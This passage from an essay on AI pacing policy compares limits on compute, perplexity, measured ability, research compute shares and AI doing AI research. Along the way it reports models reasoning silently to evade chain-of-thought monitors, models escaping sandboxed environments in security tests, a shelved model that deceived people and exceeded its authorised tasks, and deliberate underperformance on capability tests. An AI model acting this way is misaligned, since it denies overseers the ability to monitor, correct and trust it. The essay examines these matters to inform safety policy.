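Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers have a realistic way to meet. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single long pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes. He calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next stage "green-lighting". Some plans consist almost entirely of red-lighting, and he doubts that governments could keep such a plan going for decades. He wants the extra time to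 go into alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the research.

A safety-only cap could also defeat itself by restricting that research, because some discoveries improve safeguards and capability together. In the example, a method that adds one step to each leaves the risk unchanged, so developers can use it. But if officials banned the method because it raised capability, developers would lose the better safeguards too, and the ceiling would stay lower than necessary.

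### When reasoning has to stay readable

A ban on methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable looks like one of the mildest algorithm restrictions, because developers can still make models as capable as they like in other ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

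Developers rely on AI monitoring because people can't watch every action of thousands of AI agents. UK AISI, a British government body that tests leading models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one AI model usually monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

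In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Models that the institute had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less.

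In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues traced this silent ability partly to pretraining. They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure as if it had to pick from eight equally likely fragments. It follows directly from the prediction error L in the scaling law given earlier:

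perplexity = e^L

Models with lower perplexity could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Training with rewards or on text produced by other models could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contained. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale up. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reached a similar conclusion from evidence that includes OpenAI's results, so the two conclusions aren't fully independent.

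These findings mean that a rule about readability would also restrict pretraining. Suppose regulators decide that monitors become unreliable once a model can silently do more than ten minutes of a student's work. That limit would have allowed every model the institute tested before Astra, but barred Astra. To stay under it, a developer would have to keep perplexity from falling much further. Bigger models and more data both lower perplexity, so the developer would have to stop increasing training compute. Better data and better methods also lower it, so the rule would be broader than a compute cap. In practice it would limit effective compute, although the law would mention neither computing power nor ability.

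How soon that happens depends on how much of the change comes from pretraining. Astra's reported looped (recurrent-depth) design may also have contributed, and one comparison between models can't separate the two causes. If the design were the main cause, regulators could ban it without restricting pretraining.

The evidence that such a ban would work is weak. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a small looped model. The researchers gave it decisive information, told it to conceal that information, and checked whether its written reasoning still revealed how it had reached the answer. Raising the number of loops from four to eight cut the score on this test from 77.9% to 41.8% for logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% for science problems. Other kinds of problem showed smaller or different changes. Yet looped models weren't substantially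 harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth. If that also holds for large models, banning loops would achieve little.

Some evidence points the other way. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely than small ones. That makes the written steps a better guide to the answer when a model needs to write them, but it doesn't help with problems the model can solve without writing anything.

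Monitoring a model's written reasoning also remains useful as long as dangerous tasks take more reasoning than the model can do silently. A model that can silently do forty minutes of competition mathematics may still need to plan a long cyberattack in writing, where a monitor could catch it. *astra is hard to monitor*, an online post about OpenAI's own test results, predicts that within a year written reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose companies now use it for. This is one person's forecast, but the jump from six minutes to forty makes it hard to dismiss.

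Better safeguards could raise the ceiling again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes written reasoning more informative. The researchers first deliberately damaged the readability of several models, for example by training them to write less or to evade a monitor. The extra training then restored much of the lost readability. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three sets of tests. The method doesn't depend on any particular monitor's verdicts, so a model gets no direct practice at fooling one. However, a model whose written reasoning has become more informative may still be able to think without it.

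Developers could also watch a model's actions more closely, or learn to read its internal calculations. These methods could raise the ceiling, but only if the law requires that misbehaviour be detectable, rather than that reasoning be readable. Requiring detection is better, provided that regulators test the alternatives as strictly as they would test written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check in its proposed system of limits to measure how well people can monitor a model, but that it hasn't said how a model would pass.

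In *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. If governments wrote that principle into law and no substitute for readable reasoning worked, developers would have to delay pretraining. Plan A would face the same problem because it favours growth through larger training runs.

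### Thresholds in company policy

AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of certain dangerous abilities, until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. One such ability is AI research. A model counts as critical if, for example, it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. As in the formula, high ability and missing safeguards are enough to require a halt, even if the model has shown no sign of misbehaving. But OpenAI can rewrite the policy, so it is a much weaker constraint than a law.

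Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

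Anthropic met this threshold and still plans to train its next model. The case is informative mainly because of the word "expect". A limit that forecasts can trigger may take effect before anyone has built the dangerous system, which is valuable if AI could improve too quickly for regulators to react. But a company can adjust a forecast more easily than a measurement, so a regulator who relied on forecasts would need access to the evidence behind them.

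### Pauses for faults and pauses for ability

Developers sometimes shelve a model because of a fault in that particular model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision blocked one badly behaved model, but nothing suggests that it kept OpenAI below any particular level of ability for more than a few weeks.

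Weak security can also stop training without implying a limit on capability. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had isolated its models more securely before resuming frontier training. It built offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways out of supposedly secure virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. Engineers can fix holes like these and then continue training at the same level of capability.

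A safety-only cap can become a capability cap because stronger models are also better at finding security holes. OpenAI will have to secure its environments again for each generation. If a future model kept escaping from every environment that engineers could build, the security requirement would stop development at that model's level of ability. Regulators could treat the rule as a safety-only cap if a company can continue after repairing one model or one building, and as a capability cap if every company has to wait for a scientific advance.

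Anthropic's delay in training its next model falls between these cases. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. The existing safeguards were apparently good enough for existing models but not for the next one, so Anthropic briefly limited the capability of its models to what its safeguards could handle.

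The company is also trying to raise that ceiling. A commenter on the post noted that it is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial commercially, but it is a short time to solve a hard research problem. The delay is more likely to help with security, where money and engineers can produce results quickly. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether it has met the new standard.

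### The American order of June 2026

In June, the US government showed that it could stop the most advanced models without a threshold set in law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated expressly that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

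The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials objected to the models' ability, a specific fault, or the company. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the government was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without a published standard, a developer can't know what improvement would lift a ban, so the usual defence of a safety-only cap, that companies can get past it by making their models safer, no longer applies.

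### A treaty with conditions

An international agreement could set out such conditions in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty that would include the United States and China. The treaty would use a compute threshold to decide which models need scrutiny, but would not forbid training above it. Public safety institutes would set the threshold and examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make sure development paused.

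Separate audits would cover the developer's security and management. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Scholefield and colleagues would give no laboratory an exemption, whereas some earlier proposals would let a single international laboratory build models that nobody else may build.

The treaty could be mild or extremely strict, depending on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Under the first, regulators look for tests that would convince the public that a model is dangerous, and act when a model fails them. Under the second, the developer has to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Often nobody can show that a model is either dangerous or safe, and the first position would allow most such models while the second would forbid them.

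Their own treaty is closer to the second, since it says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk. But the UK institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run with rewards, but it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

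If regulators demanded that degree of rigour today, probably no frontier model would pass. The compute threshold, meant only to select models for inspection, would then become the real limit. Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the safety institutes to set the threshold. The proposals they review put regulatory thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Under a strict burden of proof, a threshold at the lower end would stop far more than frontier research.

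### Regulating by maximum risk

The AI Futures Project would put the inequality into American law. Government-approved assessors would get the same access as employees of a leading AI company and estimate the risk of its operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit. Assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from a disaster that permanently ends human control.

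The AI Futures Project gives example figures, about which it is highly uncertain. In its example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%. They think the United States could use regulation to reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

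A monthly limit says little about total risk unless regulators also know how long the period will last. If three companies used their full allowance every month and their risks were independent, the chance of disaster after n months would be:

1 − 0.99^(3n)

| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit per company that keeps total risk at 40% |
|---|---|---|
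| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 years | 84% | 0.28% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

Under a fixed monthly limit on risk, slowing AI development could give companies more months to take the permitted risk, even though the slower pace is meant to make AI safer. To offset this, regulators would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or also limit total risk. Companies might not use their full allowance, though, and the AI Futures Project expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones.

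A risk limit of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% limit allows about 14,000 times that risk per hour, for a disaster that could include human extinction. The group still thinks companies might find it extremely hard to meet, because AI would be changing so fast. Companies would need plans for a training run that produced an unexpectedly capable model, and for a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to its own data centre. Assessors would also need confidence that managers would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

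A limit on risk has practical advantages over a plain limit on speed. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, withdrawing that model helps more than slowing down, and a risk limit rewards the company for doing so. It also rewards switching to a safer design that needs ten times as much computing power, which would only set the company back in an unregulated race. And it concentrates the delay in the most dangerous stage, when stronger AI systems could contribute more to safety research.

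Assessments would still miss some risks. A company could satisfy its assessors while its work made it easier for a competitor to steal or copy a dangerous model. It would also have little reason to fund alignment research that might produce results only years later. Without that research, safeguards would eventually stop improving and the capability ceiling would stop rising.

### Is it a ban under another name?

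Opponents can reasonably suspect that a government would set a standard nobody could meet and call it a safety standard. In the made-up example, a limit as strict as the aviation rule would put the ceiling nearly 14 steps lower than a limit of 1% a month. The two laws would differ only in one number. People who want to halt AI altogether could honestly support the stricter law as a safety measure.

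Supporters reply that the ban lifts when developers show that their systems are safe. Unlike a permanent capability cap, this gives companies a reason to spend money on safeguards. Carlsmith adds that if a private company is going to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone, it should first have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for commercial flight or nuclear power, and that a neutral third party should have to certify it.

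Carlsmith also warns against very high absolute standards, because waiting does harm too. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Safe superintelligence might reduce both. Even if it eliminated them, he thinks another year of delay would be worth it if the delay cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects that reduction to be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

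Suppose, for example, that the risk from AI starts at 20% and each year of research removes a quarter of what remains. Someone who weighed only the deaths of people alive today would stop waiting after seven years, with the risk at 2.7%. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait 14 years, until it was about 0.4%. A law that required a one-in-a-million risk would hold AI back for 42 years, long after further delay had stopped being worthwhile on either view. The figures are invented and leave out the other benefits and dangers of AI, but they show that a standard can be far too strict even when the danger is real.

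The reply that such rules can be lifted is therefore persuasive only if the standard is achievable, research on safeguards can continue, and assessors can recognise success. The last condition is the weakest at present. If assessors can't distinguish a safe model from one that hides its faults, better safeguards won't raise the cap, because nobody will be able to show that they work. A sensible government may still want a temporary capability cap when nobody can tell whether a system is safe and the possible harm is permanent. But it should be open about imposing one, since voters and companies would judge a ban that might last decades very differently from a safety inspection.

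Abuse is a harder problem because it could occur even under a well-chosen standard. The AI Futures Project admits that its proposal is unusually vulnerable to a malicious government. An official could approve a friendly company's model and reject a rival's, and the rival would struggle to prove bias. Companies would also press the assessors to call their systems safe. Publishing the standard and the reasons for each decision would help, as would a right of appeal, though some evidence about dangerous models would have to stay secret. A quota on computing power restricts safe and dangerous models alike, but it binds every leading company equally, and auditors can more easily expose an official who lets a favoured company exceed it.

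## Limits on measured ability or on the use of compute for research

Some newer proposals would limit how capable a finished model may be, how much of its computing power a company uses for research, or which AI systems may help with that research. They would not cap the size of a training run or restrict the choice of algorithm. Most of these proposals appeared in the second half of 2026, and no government has tried one.

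### A ceiling on how well models predict

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that AI companies should all track their progress by perplexity. They would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

Perplexity is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model reads a sentence of four fragments and gives the fragments that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Then:

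log-perplexity = (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8 + ln 4) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

That is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely fragments. OpenAI publishes the logarithm, also called the loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the company measures it on its internal source code. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the numbers are low. The table gives Pachocki's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities they imply.

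| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

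Like the readability rule described earlier, a perplexity limit would in practice limit effective compute. A company with the design from the earlier example, which cuts training compute tenfold, could train a much better model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but under a perplexity limit it could only train an equally good model with less compute. Officials wouldn't have to find the inventors or decide whether the design was dangerous. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

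Anthropic has provided some evidence for that view. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less training compute than California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and many used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity.

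The most serious is that it covers only pre-training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal index of general ability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that training with rewards accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

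OpenAI's data support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on Epoch's ability index rose nearly twice as fast as before. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that rise. It would probably restrict companies more today, because the perplexity of OpenAI's models has been falling again since GPT-5.3. Some of the perplexity curve's shape could be measurement error, though, since OpenAI admits that it tests on little text.

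Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. In a subtler example, a developer takes a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 and makes it give 1% of fragments a probability of 10^-20 each. This raises its log-perplexity to about 1.15, which is worse than GPT-3.5's.

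An auditor who read the training code would notice either trick. Other changes have innocent explanations. Companies divide text into fragments in different ways, and a longer fragment is harder to guess. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.2 per character has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per fragment if its fragments average four characters, and 1.0 if they average five. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) deals with this by dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes, and a regulator could do the same. A company might also train its models to predict several fragments at once, or to fill in gaps. Larsen and colleagues think it could then be unclear whether the company was cheating.

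The two companies currently measure loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their loss curves, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training to push companies towards more training with rewards, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to expand this kind of training, so it's hard to say how much more of it a limit would cause. But if they couldn't improve their models through pre-training, they would surely put more effort into training with rewards.

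### What a perplexity limit would leave open

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that one of them, with enough further training, might become a superhuman AI researcher. It could then build more capable systems without breaking the perplexity limit. If they are right, the limit would slow AI development but couldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

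A perplexity limit would also create an overhang of methods, because companies would keep finding better ways to pretrain. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pre-training methods, which would be hard to define and enforce, like other algorithm restrictions. They still support a perplexity limit without this research restriction, because they think a delay is worth having and companies could improve the standard later.

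Nobody knows how big a step each limit would permit, either. Log-perplexity has a floor (E in the scaling law) whose value is unknown, which Pachocki lists as a difficulty with his own proposal. If the error above the floor falls with effective compute as it did for the small Transformers described earlier, with an exponent of 0.093, lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.4 times the effective compute with a floor of zero, 17 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 160 times with a floor of 0.6. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and different text. But regulators who chose 0.70 as the next limit could be allowing a few months of progress or several years.

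### Scores built from many tests

Kaplan would track three other things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall ability is the easiest of the three to turn into a number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does it with the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to combine 38 tests. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and fits them so that:

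expected score on the test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model whose ability is two units higher should score 88%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, explains that models don't all have to take the same tests. Regulators could therefore replace tests that had become too easy while keeping the same scale.

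Because the index measures finished models, it includes gains from rewards that perplexity misses. It also includes gains that a compute cap or a ban on certain algorithms would miss, such as those from better data or longer reasoning, provided testers let the model reason as long as its users can. But the index is an average, so it can hide a weakness in a model with a high score or a dangerous strength in one with a moderate score. The AI Futures Project suggests giving more weight to risky abilities, above all the ability to do AI research.

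A legal limit would need one agreed index. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them its own, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, another page on the same reference site. A regulator would want to keep some tests secret so that companies couldn't train for them, and would have to keep writing harder ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

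A company near the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on tests. For example, it could train the model to fail tests of AI research, then undo that training afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could give the model some extra training on AI research tasks, and if its score rose sharply, it probably already had the ability. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that anyone had trained the model to underperform. Both checks need deep access to the company, and neither would help with a model that the company had never declared.

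The group would use the index to adjust other limits, not as a ban. If measured ability rose too quickly, regulators would reduce the share of computing power that companies could use for research. This makes errors less serious, because a misleading score would only delay a correction, whereas under a ban it could let a forbidden model through.

### Banning a result that nobody can see in advance

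A developer chooses how many operations to use in training, but finds out only afterward how capable the model is. This creates a legal problem for any ban on models above a certain level of ability. A law with no exception for unexpected results would punish careful companies whose models turned out more capable than they expected, but with such an exception, any violator could claim to have been surprised. The bill from Sanders and Casar has a severe form of this problem because it would also ban systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance.

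Perplexity is a better basis for a ban than an ability index is. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows that the loss curves of language models of different sizes follow a predictable pattern, which helps developers forecast a large run from small ones. A developer can also watch the loss fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit. A law could therefore require a forecast before the run and a halt at a stated value, both of which are within a company's control.

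Scores on tests of ability are harder to forecast than training compute, and they keep changing during the later stages of training. A regulator could require developers to pause and test at intervals, with a safety margin. If a model gained two points a week and the tests took a week, a developer facing a limit of 150 could stop for tests at 148. A sudden jump in ability between tests could still take the model over the limit.

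The law could instead allow the company to make the model. If the company then found that the model exceeded the limit, it would have to report the model, protect its weights and stop using it. This would be fairer, but the model would already exist.

### Minimum shares of computing power

A company knows in advance how it will use its chips, so quotas on their use avoid this problem. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring leading companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring companies to use 100% for customers would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap while governments set up something better.

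The publication requirement means that auditors don't have to decide which research counts as safety work, which is very hard to do. If a company used its safety share to look for better training methods, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

Publishing everything could also make the safety research worse. A company wouldn't want to reveal the design of its best model, so it might run its safety experiments on an older one. The group would let companies keep some code secret with the auditors' approval. It would begin with a share of about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it for capability research, and raise the share to 25% once the rules seemed to work.

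The group assumes that published safety research would help capability research about as much as an extra 5% of compute, so companies would in effect be using 10% of their compute for capability research. The slowdown depends on the share they use now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64%. The table starts from the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate, with its range, that a tenfold cut causes a 6-fold slowdown, and assumes that smaller and larger cuts follow the same pattern.

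| Effective share for capability research | Cut from 64% | Research takes this many times as long | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3× | 3.1 | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| 10% | 6.4× | 4.2 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| 5% | 12.8× | 7.3 | 4 to 10 |

Larsen and Dean's own proposal, from November, is simpler. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would verify the figures, and capability research could use at most 15% of the compute. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027. The first row of the table fits that estimate if the explosion would otherwise take about six months. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or Scher and colleagues' treaty.

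In August, the AI Futures Project hoped to move from quotas to a limit on risk itself. Westover has since argued, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), against relying on safety cases yet, because nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerously capable model.

A quota would cover the thousands of small experiments that produce new methods, which a cap on single training runs would miss. It would also slow the search for all new methods without the list of forbidden ideas that an algorithm restriction needs. It has two weaknesses even when everyone obeys. It limits a share of compute rather than a fixed amount, so if a company's stock of chips triples, 15% supports as much research as 45% did before. The AI Futures Project also says that most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak, when it is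 less useful.

A company could cheat by disguising research as serving customers. It could pay another firm to generate training data with its models, then buy the data back, and the computation would count towards the 70%. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices, protect whistleblowers, and give auditors the same access as employees.

Some of the groundwork exists. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures. The public may still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing much of the evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

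### A cap and a tax on research compute

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero would limit the amount of compute, rather than the share, that each company could use for research and development, including training. The cap would be a set number of operations per year. A company just below the cap would pay a tax that rose with each additional unit of compute, while small companies would pay no tax.

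The tax rates in this example are invented. Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute. The first 20 are untaxed, the next 40 are taxed at 50% of their price, and the last 40 are taxed at 200%. A company that uses 80 units pays a tax equal to the price of 60 units, so its compute costs as much as 140 untaxed units. One more unit would cost three times the market price, so the company would buy it only for its most promising experiments.

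The cap sets a firm limit, which a government would want if harm comes suddenly once progress passes some speed, as it might with a loss of control. The tax is better suited to harm that grows smoothly, as it might when society has to adjust to new technology, because it discourages the least valuable research first. But the tax gets weaker as AI becomes more profitable and companies become willing to pay more, so the government would have to keep raising it.

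Calero adds a cap on single training runs as a backstop. By one estimate, final training runs use about a tenth of a company's research compute, so without the cap a company could put its whole allowance into one run about ten times the usual size. The cap also makes it harder to pass research off as serving customers, since a huge training run is difficult to disguise.

A company with an approved safety case would get a larger allowance. That would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research, but it would bring back the need for someone to judge whether a system is safe.

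Calero's main worry about enforcement is that companies would relabel their research. Auditors could subtract the compute used for customers from a company's total and compare the remainder with what it declared, but this works only if the company reports customer use honestly. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and that benefits its research, including generating training data. A company might also split into several smaller ones, each with its own allowance, so the law would have to count the compute of related companies together. The cap would also mostly restrict the leading companies, so their competitors would catch up. That might put more companies at the frontier, which could make some dangers worse.

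### Limits on AI that does AI research

A company with very few chips for research could still speed up its research if its AI systems became much better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project's third option would address this directly by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would have to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, as Parekh describes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

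The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly AI is getting better at research. For two assumed rates of improvement, the table shows what fraction of the newest model's help a company would still get from the latest model it was allowed to use.

| Waiting period | If AI's usefulness in research doubles every 3 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 97% |
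| 60 days | 63% | 89% |
| 90 days | 50% | 84% |
| 9 months | 13% | 59% |

Requiring a wait between the end of a model's training and its first use in research has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible might accept the rule, since they wouldn't expect it to affect them much. The wait also limits how often AI can improve its own successor. A nine-month wait allows this at most once every nine months, while a 14-day wait could in principle allow it 26 times a year.

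Two weeks is therefore long enough to run some tests on a new model but too short to slow research much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

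Neither a compute cap nor a ban on particular algorithms would stop a company from handing its research to a new model. This affects safety as well as the speed of progress, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals. A nine-month wait before a new model could be used for research would delay the point at which any model doing research was capable of either. The public would probably also get to use each new model before it began work on the next one, so people outside the company would have months to find the model's faults.

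To enforce the rule, auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it was AI research. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, which a company could describe as maintaining its website or improving a product. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop them if companies abused them.

A company might also technically obey the rule while using the new model indirectly. The new model could write textbooks, software tools or detailed plans, supposedly for customers, that the old model could use in its research. Auditors could ban this too, but they would have to trace where each tool and document came from. The rule also wouldn't cover human researchers or the number of chips they used, so a company could run its older models on many more chips unless a government limited research compute as well.
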